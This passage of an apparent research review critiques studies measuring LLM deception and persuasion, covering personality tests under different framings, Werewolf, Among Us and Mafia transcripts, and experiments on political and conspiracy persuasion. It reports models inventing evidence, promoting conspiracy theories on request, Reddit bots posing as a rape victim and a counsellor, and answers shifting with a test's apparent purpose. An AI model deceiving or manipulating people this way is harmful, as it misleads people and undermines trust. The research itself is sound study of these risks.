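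A model's answers also depend on the test's apparent purpose. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave seven models about 1,000 multiple-choice situations for each Dark Triad trait. In the neutral version, they told the models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In other versions, they presented the test as part of a job application or a court's psychological evaluation, without telling the models how to answer.

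Compared with the neutral version, most models gave less Machiavellian and less narcissistic answers when the job was at a psychological treatment centre, and more so when it was a senior post that involved decisions harmful to employees. The legal versions, one describing an assessment of readiness to return to society and another an assessment that could lead to treatment instead of punishment, had smaller and less consistent effects. Psychopathy scores changed less predictably, partly because many models started near zero and their scores could not fall much.

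Explicit instructions had a much larger effect. When Popa and colleagues told the models to present themselves as ruthless candidates for the senior post, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. A model that scores low in the neutral version may therefore still give Machiavellian or narcissistic answers when told to, or when a situation seems to call for them. The models may simply be answering as the kind of person who would suit the job, rather than hiding their real personalities.

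For a questionnaire to be useful, researchers would need to report how they presented it and repeat it under several framings. Using realistic situations instead of statements about oneself doesn't solve the problem, since Popa and colleagues' test used situations too. The problem also applies to Berg and Lulla's results, because in every test, including the sender-receiver task, they told the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire and had to reply with a single digit. The comparison between steered and unsteered answers is still fair, because both had the same framing. But a model might answer in a questionnaire that it would never hide a car's defect and still hide one when selling a car.

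Bargaining would be a better test. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that even sellers with ordinary personas misled buyers about their price limits. Researchers could steer or fine-tune a seller, give it a minimum price and a defect to disclose, and count its false statements and omissions. Comparing these counts with the prices it obtained would measure deception and exploitation separately in the same negotiation.

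## Measuring persuasive and deceptive language in game transcripts

To count an agent's lies, a researcher has to know what the agent knew each time it spoke. Many studies of game transcripts measure something easier, such as which words werewolves use or whether a reader can tell them from the villagers. Those measures describe how players with a reason to deceive tend to talk. They don't identify lies, because a werewolf can say true things and a villager can say something false by mistake.

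### Why special roles confuse the comparison

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,404 public messages from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf in *Tells of a Lying Machine*. Twelve models played, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each game had three ordinary wolves and a wolf king, who can shoot another player when it dies. The wolves played against four ordinary villagers and four players with special roles: a seer, a witch, a hunter and a guard.

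A seer has inspections to report and a witch has potions to explain, so a program could separate the two sides by who mentions these things. The researchers demonstrated this with a simple text classifier. It told wolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but this isn't good evidence that it detected lies. It was slightly more accurate (89.8%) at telling the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers, and neither of those groups has much reason to lie.

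For their main comparison, Cui and colleagues therefore used only 1,394 messages from ordinary wolves and 1,791 from ordinary villagers. They also left out the wolf king, who often poses as a special role, but kept ordinary wolves who falsely claimed a role. The two groups still differed in more than honesty, since wolves know who their teammates are and want a different result.

### How the word score works

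The researchers made lists of Chinese words for 12 categories, such as certainty, aggression and trust, before they analysed these games. A message's score for a category is:

score = 100 × (*T* + *P*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of words in the message, *T* is the number of words that contain a term from the list, and *P* is the number of matched terms with three or more characters, so these terms count twice. A 50-word message with one term from the certainty list scores 2 if the term has fewer than three characters and 4 otherwise.

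Models have different writing styles, and longer messages may use different kinds of words. Cui and colleagues adjusted for both with a regression:

score = the model's usual level + *β* × wolf + *λ* × length + error

"Wolf" is 1 for a wolf's message and 0 for a villager's, so *β* estimates how much their scores differ when model and length are the same. The adjustment for length isn't perfect, because the platform cut messages off at 240 characters and about 22% of them were at or near that limit.

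These are the nine categories with a statistically significant difference. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen wolf message outscores a randomly chosen villager message, before any adjustment and with ties split evenly.

| Category | Adjusted difference (*β*) | Wolf message scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Referring to others | +0.147 | 55% |
| Emotional intensification | +0.139 | 57% |
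| Certainty | +0.074 | 52% |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 | 51% |
| Hedging | +0.059 | 51% |
| Logical reasoning | +0.056 | 50% |
| Referring to oneself | +0.036 | 51% |
| Trust | +0.018 | 51% |
| Aggression | −0.122 | 44% |

Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty. This could happen because a wolf sounds sure that one player is guilty and doubtful about another, or because different wolves use different styles. The finding rules out a simple rule that deceptive players sound more confident, or that they sound less confident.

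The differences are also tiny. A *β* of 0.139 amounts to about one extra term in every 720 words. A study with thousands of messages can detect such a difference reliably, but a player who used it to identify a wolf from one message would do little better than guessing.

Wolves also used fewer aggressive words than villagers. Wolves on winning teams used fewer than wolves on losing teams (a difference of 0.146, this time including wolf kings). Avoiding aggression might help a wolf survive, but a wolf whose side is losing has more accusations to answer, so losing may lead wolves to use more aggressive words.

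### The emotion that depended on one word

The emotional-intensification list has 13 terms. When the researchers removed one of them, *tai* ("too"), the difference between wolves and villagers fell from +0.139 to +0.002. Removing any other term barely changed it.

*Tai* often has little to do with emotion. One wolf used it to call two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence. Another used it to soften a claim, in a phrase meaning "does not really support". A villager used it to call a vote too absurd. Wolves seem to use the word more, but the score doesn't show that they were more emotional.

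This matters for the study's other findings about emotion. For example, the gap between wolves and villagers appeared to widen as games went on, but that analysis used the same list. It also included only wolves who had survived to the later rounds.

### What human readers noticed

Three Chinese speakers who knew Werewolf rated 392 of the messages without seeing who had written them. They scored six qualities from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The differences below are again adjusted for model and length.

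| Quality | Wolves minus villagers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompensation (explaining too much in one's defence) | +0.417 | Yes |
| Trust performance (presenting oneself as reliable or fair) | +0.318 | Yes |
| Self-reference (focusing on one's own position) | +0.256 | Yes |
| Emotional overload | +0.190 | Yes |
| Hollow appeals (asking for trust instead of giving evidence) | +0.077 | No |
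| Certainty projection (confidence with little basis) | −0.048 | No |

The raters did find wolves slightly more emotional, but their emotion ratings correlated only weakly (0.157) with the word scores for the same messages. They didn't find more unfounded confidence in wolves, even though wolves used more words that express certainty. Counting such words doesn't show whether someone has good grounds for being certain.

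The raters agreed closely (between 0.87 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows they could apply the scale consistently. But they could all have recognised the same defensive style in an honest player, since an innocent villager under attack may also explain too much. The analysis doesn't adjust for whether the speaker had just been accused, so wolves may have sounded more defensive only because they had more accusations to answer.

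The researchers chose the four significant qualities partly because LLM annotators had already found that they differed between wolves and villagers. The human ratings support those results, but four out of six is not a fair estimate of the proportion of qualities that would differ between the two roles.

### Can an LLM judge spot a wolf?

Cui and colleagues asked five LLM judges whether a single message came from a wolf or a villager. Each judge first saw two wolf messages and two villager messages written by the same model in other games. Half of the 480 test messages came from wolves, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 60.8% for GPT-oss to 70.2% for GLM.

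With examples, GPT-oss recognised only 41% of the wolves, which means it must have recognised about 80% of the villagers. It recognised 15% of the wolves without examples. It seems to have treated most messages as innocent unless something stood out, and the examples helped it pick out signs to look for in that particular model.

The judges clearly found some information in the text, which could have been a defensive tone, a suspicious argument or a habit the model has when it plays a wolf. None of these requires a false statement, and a judge that correctly answers "wolf" after reading a true message still gets full credit.

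### Changing the speaker's identity in the same conversation

In real games, wolves and villagers speak in different situations. To remove that difference, the researchers took 200 moments when a villager had been about to speak and asked six models to write the next message. Each model saw the same public conversation three times, with different private instructions:

- It was an ordinary villager.
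- It was a wolf who wished to speak as an ordinary villager.
- It was a wolf who needed to avoid suspicion.

When told they were wolves speaking as villagers, the models used more words of certainty (+0.164) and emotional intensification (+0.095) than when told they were villagers. Removing *tai* again eliminated the difference in emotional intensification. Aggression didn't change significantly, so wolves' milder language in the real games may come from the situations they face or from what they know about their teammates. The wolves in this test didn't know who their teammates were.

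The rise in certainty is more than twice the difference found in real games, and the public context can't explain it. But identity and goal changed together, and no condition tested whether a villager told to avoid suspicion would change its language in the same way.

The villager's instructions, unlike the wolves', also included a reminder that it had no special abilities and "can reason only from public utterances". The reminder alone could have made the villagers sound less certain and rely more on logical language, which is how they differed from the wolves in this test. A fairer test would give all three the same reminder.

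### No statement was checked for truth

*Tells of a Lying Machine* measures language associated with a role, as Cui and colleagues say. They didn't check whether any of the 5,404 messages were true, so the paper doesn't compare lies with true statements. To find a sign of lying, they would need to compare a wolf's false statements with the same wolf's true statements in similar situations.

A closer comparison set wolf-side messages containing words connected with the seer against messages from real seers. Here the wolf side used more aggressive words (+0.105), whereas in the main result it used fewer than villagers did. A message containing these words doesn't necessarily show a wolf claiming to be the seer, and the wolf-side group included wolf kings. Still, the change of direction is a good reason not to treat low aggression as a sign of deception.

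### Evasive Impostors in Among Us

Milkowski and Weninger tried to label deception itself in their 1,100 games of Among Us. They first sorted nearly 35,000 meeting messages by speech act, meaning what a speaker does by saying something:

| Speech act | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Tries to get others to act | "Let's all check Electrical next." |
| Representative | Asserts that something is true | "I saw Red in Storage right before the report." |
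| Commissive | Commits to a future action | "I'll finish my tasks after this meeting." |
| Expressive | Expresses a feeling | "Sorry, I didn't notice the body." |

A fifth type, the declaration, makes something true by announcing it, as when a host ejects a player. No agent used one.

Gemini labelled 99.3% of Crewmates' messages and 98.1% of Impostors' messages as directives. Impostors made slightly more factual assertions (1.7% against 0.5%), which would fit their need to deny things and give alibis. It is hard to put much weight on a gap this small, because the two human coders agreed on only 72% of a sample of 50 messages, and Gemini agreed with them no more often. If almost every message were a directive, the coders should have found the messages easy to label.

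Gemini also sorted deceptive messages into the three types described at the start of this report. Equivocation made up 91.2%, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, while the other 6.0% were missing or impossible to classify. Gemini's labels matched people's more often on this task, at 86%.

Milkowski and Weninger attribute the rarity of outright lies to safety training, but the speech-act results offer a simpler explanation. A suggestion such as "Let's all check Electrical next" can't be true or false, so agents that rarely assert facts will rarely lie outright, whatever their attitude to lying.

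The paper also leaves unclear how it classified messages that were vague but honest. It reports types of deception for both Crewmates and Impostors and describes no category for honest messages.

The low rate of falsification may not carry over to other versions of the game. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports that Impostors without help often confessed to killings or failed to respond when challenged. Mirakhor's version of the game, AmongUs-X, gives Impostors a cover story and a choice of lies after each killing. It also includes a program that rejects messages with obvious blunders, such as self-incrimination. With that program switched on, the share of Impostors' meeting messages containing a deceptive alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%. Agents that rarely lie may therefore be held back more by not having a usable lie than by unwillingness to tell one.

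### Did evasiveness help?

None of the three types of deception predicted who won in Milkowski and Weninger's games. Equivocation had an odds ratio of 1.00, so an additional evasive message was associated with no change in the odds of winning. Falsification had an odds ratio of 0.82, which would mean lower odds of winning, but it was too rare for a reliable estimate (*p* = 0.33).

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57). The researchers interpret this as agents becoming more evasive under social pressure. But games with more ejections usually have more meetings, and therefore more messages of every kind. To test this interpretation, we would need to know whether the *share* of evasive messages rose as suspicion grew.

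Over 1,100 games, vague answers had no consistent benefit, which suggests that they are not an effective way to hide. Winning depended far more on the number of Impostors and on whether the Crewmates' discussions led to ejections. The same model played every seat, so a better liar or a more gullible crew might produce a different result.

### Do LLMs hide better than people?

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared LLMs with human players in the game Mafia. They ran 35 games in which ten GPT-4o agents, two of them Mafia, could speak whenever they chose. The 28 human games came from an existing collection and were played online by paid volunteers.

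GPT-4-Turbo then acted as a detector. It read each transcript, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named the two players it thought were Mafia. Kao and colleagues treated lower accuracy as a sign of better deception. The table shows how often the detector named at least one of the two correctly:

| Transcript up to | LLM games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
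| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| Average | 52% | 59% |
| *Random guessing* | *38%* | *40%* |

The detector named both correctly in 8% of the LLM transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that LLMs deceive better than people. They say this holds regardless of the day, but on day 4 the detector did better on the LLM games, although very few games were left by then.

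The overall gap of 6 percentage points could easily be chance. Its standard error would be about 7 points even if every transcript were independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same game appears once for each day it lasted. Part of the gap also comes from group size. Human games had 7 to 12 players and slightly fewer on average, which makes guessing easier.

The transcripts also differed greatly in length. LLM messages averaged 110 words and human messages 6. Multiplying by the number of messages gives roughly 29,500 words per LLM game and 430 per human game. Kao and colleagues argue that length didn't confuse the detector, because the detector became more accurate as it received more days of conversation. But later days also add votes and deaths, which could improve accuracy enough to hide any harm from the extra text.

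Deception is also hard to measure because how well the Mafia hide depends partly on how the innocent players talk. If LLM villagers sound suspicious, the Mafia will be hard to find even if they are poor liars. In one game, the detector flagged an innocent player for "subtly suggesting" that others were steering the conversation, which it described as a typical Mafia tactic. Kao and colleagues take the mistake as evidence that the Mafia blended in, but it may equally show that the villagers sounded like Mafia.

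The paper doesn't check whether statements are true. Its rule for the Mafia player is "we define its utterances as lies", so a Mafia member who correctly reports yesterday's vote counts as lying. The detector's explanations also relied on votes and night kills, so its accuracy reflects how well the Mafia played as well as how they talked.

### Counting persuasion techniques

A transcript can also show how hard players try to persuade. *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) used an LLM to search the conversations from 640 games of Among Us for 25 persuasion techniques. The LLM applied 23,571 tags, about 37 per game. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.67 that researchers often treat as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

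Players who used more persuasive phrases tended to win less often, possibly because a player under suspicion has more reason to plead and argue than one everybody trusts. In Diplomacy, by contrast, every tactic researchers labelled was associated with success, partly because successful players wrote more. Counts like these measure what players attempt, but can't by themselves show whether an attempt worked.

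### Separating deception from the other players' mistakes

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* measures deception without analyzing the messages. Its game, Mini-Mafia, starts with one Mafia member, one detective and two villagers. There is only one night, when the Mafia member always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the Mafia member is. The three survivors hold two rounds of discussion, then vote. The remaining villager usually has to decide which of the other two to believe.

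A Mafia member's win rate depends heavily on those two. Claude Opus 4.1 won 57 of 100 games as the Mafia when GPT-4.1 Mini played both opponents, but only 15 of 100 when Grok 3 Mini did. To separate the three players' contributions, *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* uses this formula for the Mafia's chance of winning, *p*:

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). The other terms are the Mafia member's skill at deceiving (*m*), the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows (*d*) and the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them (*v*).

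Suppose the detective is more convincing than the Mafia, with *m* − *d* = −1. A villager with *v* = 0 ignores the difference, and the Mafia wins 50% of the time. The Mafia wins 38% of the time with *v* = 0.5 and 12% with *v* = 2. A negative *v* means the villager tends to believe the less convincing player.

The researchers estimated these values for ten models from 14,000 games, which covered 140 of the 1,000 possible ways to assign the models to the three roles. The formula predicted results for combinations it had not been fitted to with an average squared error of 0.0073, 76.6% lower than the 0.0312 of a simple baseline. The paper describes that baseline as always predicting 50%, but doing so would give an error of about 0.052 on its published win counts. The baseline therefore seems to be always predicting the average win rate, about 35%, which is harder to beat. The formula predicts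 well, at least for combinations like those tested, in which the same model played at least two of the roles.

The results show why win counts alone can be a poor measure of deception. As the detective, Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role in 69.9% of games. In those games, a Mafia member could win without lying well because nobody with authority had accused them. GPT-5 Mini was the best at disclosing its role, doing so in the first round 99.8% of the time. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, choosing correctly in 85.7% of games, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 50.6%, about the same as a coin toss.

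But *m* is an estimate of how well a model escapes the vote, and deception is only one way to do that. The Mafia member won 41% of games when it spoke last, compared with 35% overall, an advantage unrelated to how well it lies. The rankings also depend on the instructions. When the researchers cut the explanation of the game from about 800 words to 12, the new deception scores correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.5).

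### Winning without deceiving

Mirakhor tested directly whether success tracks deception. In more than 8,700 games of AmongUs-X, agents were prompted to report their beliefs about one another's roles before and after each discussion. These reports made it possible to compare a model's win-based rating with separate measures of how well it detected Impostors and how well it deceived others.

The rating correlated strongly with detection for Crewmates (0.81) but only weakly with deception for Impostors (0.22). Its correlation with Impostors' survival was somewhat higher, at 0.47. An Impostor can win by staying out of sight until time runs out, which requires very little talking.

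An Impostor's win rate is a doubtful measure of how well it deceives, given the large contrast between the results for deception and detection. But Mirakhor's conclusion that win-based ratings miss deception entirely goes too far. With about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one (−0.25 to 0.60).

### Checking what players say

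Some newer benchmarks examine individual statements. *QUACK* (2026) compares each claim with a reconstruction of where the speaker went in the game. *WOLF* (2025) has both the speaker and the other players label each statement in Werewolf. The labels can show how often a player admits to deceiving and how often the others notice, though speakers may not report their own deception accurately.

Checking statements against the facts catches honest mistakes as well as lies. In AmongUs-X, agents that summarised events in their own words hallucinated at a rate of 64.5% per meeting, for example by mentioning rooms they had never visited. A structured record of what they had seen reduced this to 7.8%. Before that change, counting every false claim as a lie would have mislabelled many honest players as liars.

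*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) labels each statement by comparing it with what the speaker privately knew at that moment. A werewolf who claims to be the seer is labelled "false", and a villager who claims to be a villager is labelled "true". Questions, opinions and guesses are "neutral". PieArena's judge similarly had access to both negotiators' private instructions.

This comes closest to measuring falsification, but it misses some deception. One of the benchmark's examples of a neutral statement is "I think Paul is suspicious." That label is fair when a villager says it, but a werewolf who knows Paul is innocent would get the same label despite misrepresenting its opinion.

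### One message under seven measures

Take the wolf who called two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence". Here is what each kind of measure would record about that message:

| Measure | What it would record | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Word score | One term for emotional intensification | Style |
| Human rating of emotion | Probably little or none | Style, as a reader perceives it |
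| Label for type of deception | Perhaps equivocation, if it seems vague | Style, with a guess about intent |
| LLM judge of the speaker's side | "Wolf" or "villager" | Role, as far as the style reveals it |
| Treating all Mafia speech as lies | A lie | Role |
| Truth label based on the speaker's knowledge | Neutral, because it is an opinion | Falsehood |
| Skill estimated from wins | Nothing until the game ends | Success |

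If an honest villager had written exactly the same words, only the fifth row would be sure to change.

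## Persuading people: what strategy, false identity and permission to lie add

Asking people what they believe before and after they talk to an agent measures persuasion more directly than counting wins or votes in a game. In experiments that did this, AI seems to have changed opinions mainly by supplying a lot of information, and its manner seems to have mattered much less. Permission to lie helped mostly when the facts favoured the other side. The best-known test of false identities, on Reddit, can't show how much the identities added.

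### Eight ways to argue

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

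Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each gave it one strategy: presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, showing that other people agree, appealing to the listener's moral values, drawing out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or using techniques from parliamentary debates. The last prompt described all six strategies and let the model choose.

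The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, which focus most on the listener's values and views, did worse than the basic prompt. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points.

Prompts that led models to make more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, but this estimate is very uncertain (0.05 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts.

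Models were often less accurate when they made more claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. The share of claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%, so a listener would have heard roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points.

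The inaccurate claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. Across the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and its persuasiveness didn't change significantly (−0.7 points, *p* = 0.157). But this instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so it was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

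Training for persuasion had a similar drawback. When another model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, Llama models moved opinions by 2.3 points more, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points. As with the Stackelberg Speaker, the selection did not reward accuracy.

### AI against expert persuaders

Several of the same researchers then compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. Conversations had at most ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

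The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information strategy from the 2025 study. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
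|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters is based on the second experiment alone. The uncoached debaters trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points.

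The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

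In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain concretely what donations achieve, increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity increased it by 7 pence. As Linch points out, these amounts are fractions of a pound, and people may decide differently about larger gifts.

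### Was it the amount of information?

When the second experiment held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7. They rated the limited AI as 7.5 points more human, even though it was less persuasive.

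Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% when only accurate claims were counted. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain the AI's lead. The debaters' reported increase implies that they made only about five claims per conversation after coaching, yet they tied an AI that made about 12, so each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive. Slowing the AI down also changed more than the number of claims, since short messages leave less room for explanation and long ones may give people less chance to think of objections. The experiment shows that the AI's lead depended on how much it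 could write and how fast, and the number of claims is the most likely reason.

Style explained little of the AI's lead over human persuaders. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than people did, but adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. A voice's gender may not matter much either. *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, describes a study in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive.

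None of this evidence isolates the effect of tone, because persuaders chose their own style and the 2025 prompts changed what models argued as well as how they sounded. As with the warm bargaining agents, a direct test would vary only the tone and keep the claims the same.

### Permission to lie

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of honesty than political debates. There are usually true things to say on both sides of a political debate, but a model arguing for a conspiracy theory will often run out of good evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the person rated their belief again.

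In three of the experiments, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the other, the prompt instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A fact-checking model rated the supporting claims the model made when it argued for the theory, and the last column of the table shows the share rated false.

| Model | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
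|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When allowed to lie, the models were on average about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking one. But debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

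When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-4o argued for it in 97% of conversations, with or without its ordinary safeguards. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

A higher share of false claims didn't make a model more persuasive. Of the three newer models that complied, Claude had the largest effect in favour of conspiracy theories and the lowest share of false claims, while Gemini had the smallest effect and the highest share. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. But together with the 2025 results, this suggests that a model needs enough plausible material to persuade people, and that extra falsehoods beyond that may add little.

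### How much an accuracy instruction helps

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its persuasive effect when it argued for conspiracy theories by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, but barely changed its effect when it argued against them. So permission to lie mostly helped it promote the theories, which usually lacked evidence. A fact-checking model rated 91% of them false and 2% true.

Part of the drop came from the model no longer following its instructions. In about 15% of conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in the model's overall effect largely to these conversations, but their figures suggest that weaker persuasion mattered at least as much. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about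 7.6 points, or 64% of the earlier 11.9. This weaker effect accounts for 4.3 points of the drop, and the conversations in which the model didn't comply account for the remaining 3.

The instruction also allowed paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, for example by mentioning real government secrets without their context. Even in the most accurate quarter of the accuracy-constrained conversations, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points.

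This comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment, because Costello and colleagues ran the accuracy condition as a separate study, with people who were about 11 years younger on average. They also label its results exploratory. The instruction still probably worked, since the drop was large and false claims fell sharply.

An accuracy instruction is most useful to a company that wants its own chatbot to be accurate, because someone who wants to mislead people can leave it out. GPT-5.2's behaviour is more reassuring because the model usually didn't comply with a prompt that invited it to lie, although it still did about a fifth of the time.

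### Trust, correction and warnings

People's trust in AI rose after both the debunking and the misleading conversations. In the first experiment, it rose slightly more after the misleading ones (by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). People also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model challenged them while the misleading model agreed with them.

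The difference in trust is very small (an effect size of 0.09), and in the second experiment it wasn't statistically significant. In the paper's analysis of all four experiments, trust and ratings of the AI were slightly higher after *debunking*, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict. The safer conclusion is that misleading people didn't noticeably damage their trust.

A correction reversed the harm done by the misleading conversation in the first experiment. People learned that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI went through the first AI's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One person's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction. These conditions were ideal, though, because the correcting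 AI had the full transcript and spoke to people straight away. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never hear a correction.

Warning people beforehand can also help. It did in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), where some people read a short general warning before a model tried to change their minds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues, by at least 2 points on each, while a simple label had little effect. The statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the average, so some agreement across issues is expected. The disclosure also depends on an honest operator, because somebody running a covert campaign won't show people the prompt.

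### False identities on Reddit

In a test that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran bots on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The bots posed as invented people, who according to Linch included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The bots reportedly ranked in the 98th percentile of the forum's users for persuasiveness.

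The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment and didn't know they were arguing with software. Someone who replied to the supposed rape victim might have described an assault of their own, and someone who trusted the supposed counsellor might have acted on its advice. The Zurich researchers abandoned their study after a backlash. By contrast, Costello and colleagues obtained consent, warned people that information in the study might be inaccurate and corrected the false claims afterwards.

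These identities were lies even if the arguments were sound. Readers may also treat an invented personal experience as evidence for a claim, and they have no way to check it.

But the 98th percentile reflects everything the bots did, including how well they argued, so it doesn't show what the identities contributed. It also compares the bots with human users, who choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. A user who publicly says that a reply changed their mind may also be acknowledging a good point, and we don't know whether the change lasted.

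Linch compares the result with a test by OpenAI, in which paid raters put GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from the same kind of forum. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the gap between the two percentiles is about 1.3 standard deviations. This gap doesn't show how much the false identities added, because OpenAI's test used raters' opinions of an argument, while the other used the reactions of people whose own views were at stake.

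Linch argues that the deception makes the Reddit test more realistic, since people who misuse AI persuasion won't follow ethical rules either. That is a fair point about what such bots would do, and the test shows that a model will invent a painful biography to win an argument. But it is much weaker evidence of how well an invented biography persuades people. A better experiment would give consenting participants the same arguments with and without an invented biography, then tell them about the deception.

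Seeming human may not help much by itself. The slowed-down AI in the experiment with debaters persuaded less even though it seemed more human, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect. Claiming to have lived through the events under discussion is a much more specific lie and could have a larger effect.

### Eight covert weeks against one open conversation

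Participants in most of these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of three experiences:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, for eight weeks
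- an ordinary chatbot
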